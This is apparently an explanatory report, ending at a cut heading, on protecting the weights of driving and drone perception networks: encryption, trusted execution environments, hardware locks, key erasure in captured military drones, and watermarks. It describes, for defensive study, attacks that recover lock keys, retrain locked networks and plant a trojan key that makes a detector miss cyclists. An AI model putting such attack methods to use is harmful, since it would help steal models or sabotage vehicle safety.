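| Page-sized encryption (estimate for ResNet-18) | 5 | 50 ms | No |
| TEESlice | 4.4 to 6.2 | 44 to 62 ms | No |
| Whole network in a TEE | 38 | 380 ms | No |

The figure for MirageNet is the least certain. Zheng and colleagues report that the TEE needs less than a millisecond per layer, but at 0.3 milliseconds each, 50 layers would add 15 milliseconds and exceed the budget. The test computers also differed from one another and from those in cars, so only the large differences in the table are meaningful.

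On the desktop computer, the smaller ResNet-18 took 3.5 milliseconds per picture without protection and 15 to 21 with TEESlice, so some versions would just fit in the time available. A maker can also let the TEE finish one frame while the accelerator starts the next. The system then keeps up with the camera, but each decision still comes later. A car at 100 km/h travels 0.8 metres in 30 milliseconds.

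### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would let the network run without decrypting the weights. It allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers, producing an encrypted result that decrypts to the correct answer. The operating system and the accelerator would handle the weights only in encrypted form, so a side channel on the accelerator would reveal only encrypted numbers.

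Zhang and colleagues rule out computing on encrypted numbers for phones and similar devices because it takes too much computing power, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues also warn that it may be impractical on them. In the usual methods, multiplying two encrypted numbers requires a long calculation with thousands of large numbers. Each calculation also adds a little random error, which the computer has to remove at intervals with a step that takes even more computing. Even the simple rule that turns negative totals into zero is difficult to apply, because the computer can't determine whether an encrypted number is negative. If this made the network a thousand times slower, the 10 milliseconds in the example would become 10 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 280 metres.

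Homomorphic encryption is best suited to a customer who sends encrypted data to someone else's computer and keeps the key. Even with faster chips, a car would have to decrypt the network's result on board before it could brake, so it would have to carry the key. In the simplest arrangement, the same key also decrypts the weights, so the maker would again have to hide it in a part of the chip that the car's owner can't read.

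## Can a copied network be made useless without a key?

Researchers have built hardware locks that make a copied network no better than guessing on any device without the right key. They have tested these locks almost only on small image classifiers, and attackers have recovered the keys of two designs. A hardware lock changes the weights or the chip so that the network fails unless a secret key is present. The maker then has to hide only a short key, even if a thief can copy the file.

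Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, distinguish three things a thief might do. He can copy the locked file, recover usable weights from it, or query the genuine device without breaking the lock. A lock that makes the copied file useless may not prevent the other two.

### Flipping the signs of neurons' sums

In hardware-protected neural networks (HPNN), which Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, introduced, each locked neuron has one bit of a secret key in the chip. If the bit k is 1, the chip flips the sign of the neuron's sum:

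y = max(0, (−1)ᵏ × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

The owner trains the network with the flips in place, so the weights work only with that key. For example, a layer might have two neurons, one for the right-hand edge of a lane marking and one for the left. The right-edge neuron has a key bit of 1, so the file contains the weights −1, 0 and 1 and a bias of 0.2, with the opposite signs to those used earlier. The left-edge neuron has a key bit of 0, the weights −1, 0 and 1, and a bias of −0.2.

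| Three pixels | Right-edge neuron with key | Right-edge neuron without key | Left-edge neuron, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 (right-hand edge) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (grey asphalt) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 (left-hand edge) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Without the key, the layer misses the right-hand edge and responds to bare asphalt, and these errors carry into later layers. Chakraborty and colleagues measured accuracy drops of 73 to 80%. Flipping a sign takes hardly any time, but the chip needs a circuit to do it.

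### Changing all the weights, or a few hundred

*Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) encrypts every weight. The chip derives a separate key for each weight from one master key. The owner XORs each weight with its key, then replaces the result using a fixed table from the AES cipher. XORing the weight 23 with the keystream from the earlier example gives 10100101, which the table changes to 00000110, or 6. The device reverses both steps each time it processes a picture.

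With the right key, the networks locked with Deep-Lock were as accurate as before, and with wrong keys they were no more accurate than random guessing. Locking hardly slowed the two smaller networks but noticeably slowed the largest, which had 1.25 million weights. A driving network with 10 billion weights that processed ten pictures a second would need 100 billion decryptions a second, so it would need dedicated circuits, as Tessera would. Deep-Lock also has the same weakness as ordinary encryption, because the device has to calculate with the correct weights.

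In *NNSplitter*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023) alter only a tiny share of the weights and store the corrections in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A program trained by trial and error chooses the parts of the network where changes do the most damage. Altering 275 of the 11.17 million weights in a ResNet-18 this way reduced its accuracy from 93% to 10%, whereas altering the same number at random left it at 91%.

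The method picks only weights that were almost equal to begin with, in this case about −0.0012, so the TEE needs to store only that one value and the 275 positions. Suppose the owner changes one of these weights to 0.4 and its input is 2. The accelerator's sum is then too high by 2 × 0.4012, or about 0.8, and the TEE subtracts this error before the next layer.

The secrets take up about a kilobyte, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure the delay the TEE adds. The altered weights are spread over all the layers, so the TEE has to run repeatedly for each image. This delay could take up much of a vehicle's time budget, as with MirageNet.

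### A lock that checks the picture

*LymphNode* (Pei, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a method that adds a fixed disturbance to the network's intermediate results and cancels it only if the picture carries a secret mark. The mark is a 32-bit key hidden in fine digits of 32 results from the first layer. An authorised device invisibly alters each picture so that these digits match the key. An unmarked picture has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching.

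The owner can add this lock to a finished network without retraining it. Calculating an effective disturbance required only 50 to 100 sample pictures, which can come from a similar public collection. The lock added about a millisecond per picture, which is short enough for a camera running at 30 frames a second.

The results below are for ten-class classifiers, so guessing gives about 10% accuracy. The HPNN figures are averages over 16 wrong keys, from *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* by Li, Zhao and colleagues.

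| Lock | Network | Weights | Accuracy with key | Accuracy without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPNN, 128-bit key | Small digit classifier | 218,000 | 98.1% | 7.5% |
| HPNN, 196-bit key | ResNet-18 | 11 million | 95.2% | 94.9% |
| Deep-Lock | Small image classifier | 1.25 million | Unchanged | About 10% |
| NNSplitter | ResNet-18 | 11 million | 93.1% | 10.0% |
| NNSplitter | VGG-11 | 28 million | 92.4% | 10.8% |
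| LymphNode, 60% of channels disturbed | ResNet-18 | 11 million | 94.5% | 13.6% |

The second row shows that locking neurons may not protect a large network. With 196 locked neurons, ResNet-18 worked almost as well with a wrong key as with the right one, so a thief could have used the copy. The other neurons presumably made up for the errors. LymphNode's protection also depends on how much of the network it disturbs. When it disturbed 20% of the channels instead of 60%, ResNet-18 still got 88.6% of unmarked pictures right.

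### Recovering the key by querying a genuine device

Li and colleagues recovered every bit of the HPNN keys in all their tests. They assume the thief has the locked file and can query a genuine device, but can't read the key from its chip. Since the thief already knows the weights, he has to find only one bit per locked neuron, a far smaller task than the query extraction described earlier.

In the example above, the right-edge neuron's stored sum is exactly zero when the pixels are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. The thief darkens the first pixel to 0.29, and the stored sum rises to 0.01. If the key bit were 0, the neuron would switch on and the device's output would change, but the output stays the same. He then brightens the pixel to 0.31 and the output changes, so the chip must be flipping the sign and the key bit is 1. The left-edge neuron is off throughout, so it doesn't affect the result.

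The attacker works through the network layer by layer, because the earlier key bits determine which pictures bring a later neuron to zero. In some layers he can't change one neuron's sum without changing others, so he treats the unknown bits as adjustable numbers between −1 and 1 and trains them until the copy's outputs match the device's. He checks the result by predicting where neurons in the next layer will switch, and corrects the least certain bits if the predictions fail.

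| Network | Key bits | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 128 | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| ResNet-18 | 196 | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer with 12 blocks | 196 | 95,808 | 1 hour 52 minutes |

At ten pictures a second, a car's computer would process the 122,744 pictures for ResNet-18 in under three and a half hours. The thief would face the same obstacles as someone solving for the weights. Control of the operating system may let him bypass the cameras and read the network's scores, but 8-bit rounding could still make the attack fail.

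Li and colleagues expect their method to work on other locks that add key bits to individual neurons or weights, and recommend building the key into the accelerator's arithmetic units instead. *LLA* (2025) describes a similar design, in which circuits at the output of the accelerator's multiplier grid shuffle intermediate values according to the key. It is meant for generative models, so it may suit driving networks built around a language model. Outside researchers would need to attack it extensively before a carmaker could rely on it.

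### Finding a key from the locked file alone

Other locks take the key from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a measurement of tiny manufacturing differences unique to each chip. The maker doesn't have to store the key, and a copied file doesn't work on a cloned machine. One such lock, for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, used 256 key bits to decide which neighbouring columns of weights to swap. Its designers relied on the enormous number of possible keys for security.

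Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, found 217 of the 256 key bits in about seven minutes, without trying every possible key. They tested both values of one bit at a time on 5,000 labelled pictures and kept the value that gave the higher accuracy. Accuracy rose from 58% to 93%, close to the original 96%. They had used the same key for all three layers, which made the search easier, but they never queried a genuine device.

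The attack worked because each correct bit improved the network a little. *IDEA* (2024) describes another lock with this property, although its key is in the input pictures. One wrong bit out of 1,024 lowers accuracy by only about 4%, and 13 wrong bits lower it by more than 40%. A safer lock would give a thief no sign of progress until the whole key was right.

### Retraining the locked network

A thief can also ignore the key and retrain the locked network with his own pictures. Researchers usually simulate this by using 10% of the original training data, or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures. HPNN did badly in this test. According to Alam and colleagues, retraining brought an HPNN-locked network to 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 82.4% on pictures of clothing. Networks locked with NNSplitter and LymphNode recovered only to 48.8% and 52.5% on CIFAR-10, and those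 locked with Deep-Lock never did better than chance.

The Deep-Lock result shows that its encrypted weights are a useless starting point for retraining. A thief can still discard them and train a new network on his own pictures, so the stolen file helps him only if the retrained copy beats that new network. Zhou and colleagues assume that a thief has little data, since otherwise he could train a competitive network himself. A rival carmaker has plenty of data but may still want a better-trained network.

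Failed retraining is also weak evidence that a defense will stop cleverer attacks. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, a thief who retrained the disguised weights directly did worse than one who started from the free network. But the study's own attack recovered the weights, and the resulting copies performed 1.45 times as well as copies made without them, nearly matching the 1.46 times for unprotected weights.

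NNSplitter may have a similar weakness when the owner has adapted a free network. A thief could compare the stolen copy with the free original and look for the few hundred weights that changed most. Zhou and colleagues kept the altered weights within the network's normal range, and cutting off extreme values restored less than 50% accuracy. They did not test a comparison with a free original.

### Querying the device despite the lock

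HPNN, Deep-Lock and NNSplitter don't stop anyone from training an imitator on the genuine device's answers, which are still correct. LymphNode is meant to prevent this. With 50,000 unmarked pictures, an imitator reached 15% accuracy, compared with 85% when it copied an unprotected network.

That protection would be much weaker in a car, because the car's computer has to mark the pictures from its own cameras. A thief could record the network's correct answers during normal driving, and one who controls the marking program could have it mark any picture. Pei and colleagues assume an attacker can't read the device's memory, and they concede that someone who could change the network's parameters could bypass the lock. They also expect that rounding to 8-bit numbers could destroy the mark.

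### Tests on detectors and driving networks

Nobody appears to have published a test of such a lock on a driving network of current size. The largest network in the table comparing the locks, VGG-11, has 28 million weights. Openpilot's has more than 13 times as many, and Tesla's about 350 times as many. VGG-11 is also a classifier, which gives one answer for a whole picture, while a vehicle needs the position of every object.

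The closest test is by Nagamori, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *Access Control with Encrypted Feature Maps for Object Detection Models*. They locked SSD300, an object detector from 2016 that works on pictures of 300 by 300 pixels, by shuffling the channels of one layer's output in a secret order. The score, from 0 to 1, depended heavily on which layer they chose:

| Shuffled layer output | Score with key | Score without key |
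|---|---|---|
| 4th of 11 | 0.761 | 0.002 |
| 8th | 0.768 | 0.353 |
| 10th | 0.771 | 0.718 |
| Unprotected detector | 0.769 | 0.769 |

SSD300 finds objects using several layers at once, so a lock near the end leaves most of them working. On a harder image collection with 80 kinds of object, the detector locked at the 4th output still scored 0.045 without the key, and 0.149 with it. Many vehicle detectors also combine several layers, so a maker would have to check that a lock disables all of them.

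Nagamori and colleagues tried 100 random keys as an attack, which is a weak test because the number of possible keys is enormous. They also count the choice of layer as part of the secret, but a thief would have only 11 layers to try.

### When the lock fails on the road

If a car's computer checks an encrypted file's signature after decryption, it detects a wrong key and can refuse to start the car. A locked network with a wrong key still produces bounding boxes and paths, but some are wrong. Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026), in *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, make copies inaccurate instead of unusable, partly because a thief is then less likely to notice the lock. If the key in a genuine car is faulty, the driver might also fail to notice that the network is inaccurate.

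Suppose one wrong key bit lowers the share of pedestrians a network recognises from 99% to 95%. The network would then miss one in 20 instead of one in 100. Key bits can go wrong through a memory fault, or because heat and age change a chip's fingerprint. Repairs are also a risk, because if a garage replaces the part that supplies the fingerprint, someone has to encrypt the network again for the new part.

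LymphNode could fail on single frames. When Pei and colleagues moderately compressed marked pictures, the network accepted at most 99.8% of them. At that rate, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would lose one about every 17 seconds. A tracking program could make up for a single missing frame, but it could miss a braking car if several in a row were lost.

An attacker could also choose a wrong key on purpose. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) describes a key that lowered a locked accelerator's accuracy by 74% on one chosen class of inputs and by an average of 1.7% on the others. In a car, such a key could make the network miss cyclists while still passing most ordinary tests.

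A maker can prevent many of these failures by storing a hash of the correct key and comparing it each time the car starts. The hash is of no practical use to a thief if the key is long and random, but the check needs protection against tampering. If a fault occurs during a journey, the car would need a second, unlocked network good enough to bring it to a safe stop. A thief could copy that network too, but would gain much less from it. A drone can't pull over to the roadside, and Oesch and colleagues warn that quarantining a healthy one can do as much harm as an attack.

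## What protects the network in a drone that is captured?

The most practical protection is to encrypt the stored weights and have the crew load the key just before launch, so that the key is erased when the drone loses power. At least one type of Russian drone used in Ukraine had no such protection, and Ukrainian investigators read the maps and targeting code on its unencrypted computer. Nobody appears to have publicly reported recovering a network's weights from a captured drone, although that computer's storage probably contained them.

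### How a captured drone differs from a car

If Tesla suspects that someone has opened one of its computers, it can stop sending that computer new keys. A drone in an enemy laboratory never contacts its maker again, so the maker can't revoke anything. The laboratory may also belong to a state, which could easily afford the voltage attacks used on Tesla's computers. Preparing such an attack can take months, but repeating it on another captured drone with the same chip may take only minutes. States do study what they capture. Iran, for example, seized an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 and later displayed copies of it.

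Shielding adds weight, which reduces a drone's payload or range, and protection that draws power shortens its flight. A drone's computer may also restart in mid-air if the power dips, with nobody on board to enter a password.

An army is better off than a carmaker in other ways. Its enemy can't buy an intact drone and often has only burnt or broken pieces. A soldier usually handles each drone shortly before it flies and can load a secret then. That secret may need to stay safe for only weeks, whereas a carmaker's has to last as long as the car is on the road, which can be ten years or more.

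### Which computers investigators found

Ukraine's military intelligence service publishes details of the foreign parts it finds in Russian weapons. In June 2025 it described the V2U, an attack drone that can search for and select targets by itself. Its computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, as Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. The drone had only one satellite navigation module. According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, it probably navigated by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain.

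The same month, the service took apart a Shahed of the new MS series that Ukrainian forces had shot down in Sumy Oblast, and found a Jetson Orin and an infrared camera (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* also reports a Jetson module in the Lancet-3. In August 2026, investigators identified another Jetson module in the S-71 Monochrome cruise missile. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) concluded only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI.

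That caution is justified because a module can survive a crash that destroys its storage, and a readable storage chip may hold only encrypted files. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that a chip on a board proves only that the hardware was there.

The best evidence about software comes from the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone. On July 6, 2026, one crashed near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Its operators had sent it towards the station, and its software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, citing The New York Times, reports that investigators had Jetson modules from this attack and from intact test drones. None of the modules was encrypted, so the investigators could read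 the terrain images used for navigation and the code that specified which types of object to attack.

| Weapon | Computer found | What investigators reported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 | Nvidia Jetson | Nothing |
| V2U | Nvidia Jetson Orin | Nothing |
| Shahed, MS series | Nvidia Jetson Orin | Nothing |
| S-71 Monochrome missile | Nvidia Jetson Orin | Nothing |
| Molniya | Nvidia Jetson Orin | Terrain images and targeting code |

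Recovering a list of target types doesn't prove that the investigators also recovered the network, because a program can store the words "propane tank" in one file and the millions of weights used to recognise such a tank in another. But they could probably copy the weights too, since the drone needed them on board to fly without a radio link and the investigators had intact modules with open storage. An intelligence service would have good reason not to announce that it had copied them.

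Russia makes a similar claim about the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses. On December 6, 2026, the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin announced that his engineers had broken into its computer. *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (Миронов, 2026) reports that they made the computer fly simulated missions and destroy simulated targets until they understood how it worked. Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026) adds that they gained access to protocols, software libraries and data sets. Neither account mentions weights, and Kuzyakin offered no evidence that outsiders could check.

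If the claim is true, the simulation may matter more than the files. Someone who can feed a drone's computer artificial pictures and watch what it attacks can test camouflage on it or train another network to imitate it, even if the weights stay encrypted. In Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026), the military commentator Yuri Knutov predicted that Russian engineers could adapt the Hornet's machine vision for their own weapons and spacecraft. This is his opinion, and nothing in the article indicates that he had examined the drone's software.

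### Loading the key before launch

An encrypted disk gives little protection if the drone can unlock it by itself, because a captor can connect a battery and attack the running system. The crew can instead store only encrypted weights on the drone and supply the key at launch. A launch station sends the key over a cable, and the drone's computer keeps it in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. Decrypting a 10-megabyte detector takes a fraction of a second. If the drone crashes and its battery comes loose, the key is lost and the captor can't decrypt the weights.

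Encrypting the stored weights doesn't protect them if the battery stays connected, because the computer may keep running with the key and the decrypted weights in its memory. Memory also doesn't clear immediately when it loses power. In 2008, Alex Halderman and colleagues at Princeton University showed that ordinary memory chips cooled to about −50 °C lost less than 1% of their bits in ten minutes without power. The Jetson Orin encrypts its memory by default, which should make the data unreadable if someone cools and removes the chips.

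If the computer restarts in flight, it loses the key and the drone can no longer recognise anything. The maker can keep the key in a small memory with its own battery, so that the computer can fetch it again. But a memory that draws a millionth of an ampere could run for over 20 years on a 200 milliampere-hour coin cell, and a captor would find the key still there. The memory therefore needs a timer that erases the key soon after the planned end of the flight.

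The launch stations also need protection. If one station holds the keys for a thousand drones, capturing it exposes all their files. As with cars, giving every drone its own key doesn't help once a captor has broken into one drone.

### Erasing too late or by mistake

Erasing the encryption key works better than erasing the weights. Overwriting a large file is slow, and it is unreliable because flash storage often writes new data to a different place and leaves the old data behind for a while. Destroying a 256-bit key stored in suitable memory takes almost no time and makes every copy of the weights encrypted with it useless.

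Deciding when to do this is difficult. Loss of the radio link is a poor signal, because jamming cuts the link to many drones that are flying normally, and those are the drones that most need their networks. An enemy who knew that the drones relied on this signal could disable a whole wave of them with a jammer. The signal also can't work on a drone like the Molniya, in which investigators found no radio antennas. A hard impact, a long period without movement or the end of the planned flight time are better signs, though a reusable drone may land hard or wait on a roof to watch a road.

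A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let c be the chance that the enemy captures the drone, m the chance that erasure then comes too late, V the loss if the network leaks, f the chance of erasing by mistake on any other flight, and M the cost of that failed flight. The expected loss per flight is:

L = c × m × V + (1 − c) × f × M

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the enemy captures 5% of the drones in good enough condition to study, a leak costs $200,000, and a failed flight costs $20,000.

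| When the drone erases its key | Too late (m) | By mistake (f) | Expected loss per flight | Average flights until the first leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as the link fails | 5% | 20% | $4,300 | 400 |
| On impact, or after ten minutes without a link | 20% | 2% | $2,380 | 100 |
| When someone opens the case | 60% | 0.1% | $6,019 | 33 |
| Never | 100% | 0% | $10,000 | 20 |

With these numbers, the ten-minute rule is best. If a leak costs only $10,000, perhaps because a new network will soon replace the old one, erasing when the case is opened is best, at $319 per flight. The ten-minute rule then costs $480, barely less than the $500 for never erasing. Erasing as soon as the link fails still costs over $3,800, nearly all of it from drones that the owner disabled himself.

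The formula gives every leak the same weight as the first. When all the drones carry the same network, the enemy learns little from a second leak, so the last column may be more useful to an army that flies many of them. No realistic trigger keeps a mass-produced drone's network secret for long. At 20 flights a day, the ten-minute rule would keep it secret for five days on average, compared with one day without erasure.

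### Sealed cases and explosives

A tamper-sensing enclosure wraps the computer in a mesh of fine wires. A small circuit measures the mesh continuously and erases the key if someone cuts or drills through it. Payment terminals and banks' security modules have long used this method.

In a drone, the mesh has to withstand vibration, cold and hard landings without setting off a false alarm. It also traps heat, and a computer running a network may give off 10 watts or more. If the enclosure weighs 50 grams and the drone carries 500, it takes up a tenth of the payload. The sensing circuit needs its own battery to keep working after a crash, and the designer should ensure that the key is erased when that battery runs down. Otherwise a captor can wait for the battery to run down, or cool it until it fails. An enclosure may not stop a captor who measures radio emissions from outside, but nobody appears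 to have recovered a complete network that way.

The explosive that an attack drone carries may not destroy its computer. DroneXL published a photograph of a Jetson Orin from a downed drone, scorched but with its casing still recognisable. The warhead may also fail to go off, and a drone on a test flight may not carry one. A separate charge beside the storage chip would be more reliable, but it would endanger the people who load, repair and recover the drone. A commercial operator could hardly fly a drone with such a charge over a town.

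A circuit can instead send a high voltage through the storage chip. This is safer than an explosive, but the designer would have to test that it destroys the memory cells, because burning only an outside connection would leave them readable. A false alarm is also harder to recover from than with key erasure, because a crew can reload a missing key in seconds but has to replace a destroyed chip.

### Carrying only what one mission needs

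A maker can reduce the loss by putting less in the drone. A drone sent to find lorries on one road doesn't need a network that also recognises ships, aircraft and radar stations. In October 2026, Kuzyakin described the Hornet in roughly these terms, saying that it flies a set distance to a road, turns along it and then searches for the object types in its database (Lenta.ru, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*, 2026). He was belittling an enemy weapon, but such a design would also reveal less to whoever captured the drone.

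The large network, the recordings and the labels stay at the base, where engineers can use them to train small networks for the drones by distillation. A captor who wants a general detector for his own drones gets only part of one from each drone, though he can collect more parts from others. He can still use a small network to work out exactly how to hide a lorry from it. He may also learn what the enemy plans to attack, as Ukraine learned from the targeting code in the Molniya what kind of object Russia was hunting.

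Stored maps should be protected the same way. A drone that navigates by terrain images carries pictures of its route, which can reveal where it started and where other drones will follow. The crew can load only the strip the drone needs, but the drone will then get lost if the wind carries it too far off course.

### American rules and commercial practice

The US Defense Department has had an anti-tamper policy since 1999. Its Directive 5200.47E, first issued in 2015, covers engineering measures that prevent or delay the study of critical technology in American weapons. The measures are meant to stop an opponent from developing countermeasures, copying the technology or altering the system. All three aims apply to a perception network. The department doesn't publish the techniques it requires, so outsiders can't judge how well they would protect a network's weights.

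In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported early problems with the policy. Programme managers disagreed about which technologies were critical, and no organisation had a complete view of all the programmes. Adding protection late raised costs and delayed some weapons. One programme had trouble fitting the techniques and settled for less secure alternatives. In 2008 the office found that the department had made some improvements but still lacked common direction for carrying out the policy.

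Those audits are old and concern conventional weapons, but drones make both difficulties worse. A manager has to decide whether a network is critical when a new version may arrive next month. The manager also has to justify the cost of a sealed enclosure on an aircraft meant to be cheap enough to lose.

Commercial drone makers mostly write about protecting their customers' photographs, flight logs and radio links. DJI's security papers describe measures such as signed firmware and encrypted storage, which also make it harder to reach a neural network on the drone. Its Mavic 2 Enterprise, introduced in 2018, let the owner require a password whenever the drone was switched on. This resembles loading a key before launch, although DJI offered it to protect access to the drone and its data.

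Outside tests show why a description of security measures is not enough to establish that a drone is secure. In 2023, researchers led by Nico Schiller at Ruhr University Bochum reported 16 flaws in DJI drones, some of which let an attacker run their own code. DJI took steps to fix them, but a captor can keep a drone from receiving updates, so a fix may not protect drones that were captured before installing it.

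### Replacing the network instead of hiding it

Some people who build drones for the war think secrecy isn't worth the effort, because both sides constantly capture each other's machines and software can change within weeks. On this view, a month spent engineering a tamper-proof case would be better spent on the next network. Russia, for example, began test flights of the AI-guided Molniya in May 2026, and by early July the drone was hitting targets without a control antenna. According to DroneXL, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told The New York Times that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes to correct them.

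The argument is strongest when the captor wants to deceive the drone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an army replaces its network every 21 days. With the ten-minute rule, the enemy gets a readable drone after five days on average. If he then needs seven days to break into it and 14 to design and distribute new camouflage, he is ready on day 26, after the army has already replaced the network he studied. Without encryption or erasure, he might have a readable drone after one day and its weights after two. His camouflage would then be ready on day 16 and work for five days. Modest protection is therefore far more useful when the army replaces its network often, because the protection only has to last until the next version.

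But a new version doesn't remove every old weakness. If engineers retrain the same architecture on mostly the same pictures, camouflage that fooled the old network may also fool the new one. The update also has to reach every drone, including those stored in crates near the front for months. And a captor who compares several versions can see which mistakes the makers corrected and which they apparently haven't noticed.

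Replacing the network does even less against a captor who wants to use it himself. A detector that recognises tanks today will still recognise most of them next year, even if its original owner has switched to another network. According to Life.ru, Kuzyakin told TASS that Russian engineers who work on autonomous drones are interested in both the achievements and the mistakes of American developers. For a cheap drone with a network trained on public pictures, an army can reasonably rely on a launch key and frequent updates. A network trained on years of secret recordings justifies a heavier case and a few lost flights, or a decision not to send it over enemy territory at all.

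## How can an owner prove that a network was copied, and what does the law allow?

An owner can easily prove that a rival has an exact copy of a network if an expert can compare the two sets of weights. It is harder to prove that a rival trained another network to imitate the original. Even clear proof of imitation may not win a lawsuit, because trade secret law in the United States and the European Union generally lets a company buy a competitor's car, take it apart and learn from it. The owner may therefore have to rely on a contract or on laws against breaking technical locks.

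### Hiding a message in the weights

Training usually starts from random numbers, so two companies that train the same architecture separately end up with unrelated weights. If billions of weights match in two files, either one is a copy of the other or both derive from the same earlier network. The second could happen innocently if two carmakers both adapted a free network such as Alpamayo. A thief can disguise a copy by changing it, but light changes don't hide much. Kim and colleagues pruned an Alpamayo network and left about 60% of its weights unchanged, so an expert would still recognise it.

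A watermark is a mark that the owner deliberately puts into a network to show later where it came from. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a 256-bit message in one layer of an image classifier. They averaged the weights across the layer's sliding windows, which left 576 numbers. Each bit of the message has its own secret list of 576 random numbers. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each averaged weight w by the matching secret number x and adds up the products:

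b = 1 if x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ ≥ 0, otherwise b = 0

Suppose there were only four averaged weights, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, and the secret numbers were 1.1, −0.5, −0.3 and 0.8. Multiplying each weight by its secret number and adding the results gives 0.22 + 0.05 − 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.39, which is above zero, so the bit is 1. During training, the owner adds a penalty for sums on the wrong side of zero. A large network has many sets of weights that work equally well, and the penalty steers training towards one that also contains the message. The marked classifier got 7.97% of its test pictures wrong, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one.

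In an unrelated network, about 128 of the 256 bits would match by chance, so the mark can lose many bits and still be convincing. It had no errors after further training, or after Uchida and colleagues set the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero. When they set 80% to zero, two bits were wrong. Writing a second message into the same layer changed 30.9% of the bits, though only 0.4% in a larger layer. Even in the worse case, 177 bits still match, and the chance of that many matches in an unrelated network is less than one in a billion.

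Uchida and colleagues expected rounding to 8 bits to harm the mark less than pruning does, but they did not test it. Their expectation is plausible because rounding errors are small and go in both directions, so they mostly cancel out in the sum. *WaterMAS* (2024) tests rounding to between 2 and 16 bits, among other changes, on a marked network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel.

The main drawback is that the owner needs the suspect's weights, which a rival won't hand over voluntarily. *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2022) also notes that a thief can easily spoil a mark in the weights without changing the network's results, for example by rescaling neurons as described earlier.

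### Secret pictures with the wrong labels

An owner can read a watermark in a network's behaviour from its answers alone. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues chose 100 abstract pictures, gave each a random label such as "automobile", and mixed them into the training data. Only the owner knows these trigger pictures and their labels.

| Kinds of object | Ordinary accuracy, unmarked | Ordinary accuracy, marked | Triggers matched, unmarked | Triggers matched, marked |
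|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.4% | 93.8% | 7% | 100% |
| 100 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 1% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 66.6% | 66.5% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose an expert shows a suspect network 20 triggers, and an unrelated network would match each label one time in ten. The chance of exactly k matches is C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k triggers out of 20. For 15 matches, that is 15,504 × 0.1¹⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 9.2 × 10⁻¹². Adding the chances of 16 to 20 matches shows that an unrelated network would match at least 15 labels with a probability of about 9.5 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 105 billion.

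This figure depends heavily on the one in ten. If the pictures happen to look a little like their assigned labels, unrelated networks may match far more often:

| Matches out of 20 | Chance if unrelated networks match 10% | Chance if they match 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 13% | 99.9% |
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 99.4% |
| 10 or more | 1 in 140,000 | 59% |
| 15 or more | 1 in 105 billion | 2.1% |

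The calculation also assumes that matches are independent, but networks trained on similar road pictures may share some mistakes. An expert should therefore measure the match rate on real networks that nobody suspects. *DeepTracer* (2025), which describes a mark meant to survive imitation, found that a 20% match separated stolen networks from unrelated ones in its tests. That threshold is less reliable with fewer triggers. If an innocent network matches one trigger in ten on average, it would reach 20% about once in 500 tests with 100 triggers, but about once in eight with 20.

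The owner also has to prove that the triggers existed before the dispute. Adi and colleagues propose publishing a cryptographic commitment in advance, for example a reliably dated hash of the pictures, their labels and a random number. The hash keeps the pictures secret but makes any later change to them detectable. A test usually reveals the triggers it uses, and a thief can then train the network to answer them differently, so an owner should keep several sets.

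### How thieves remove marks

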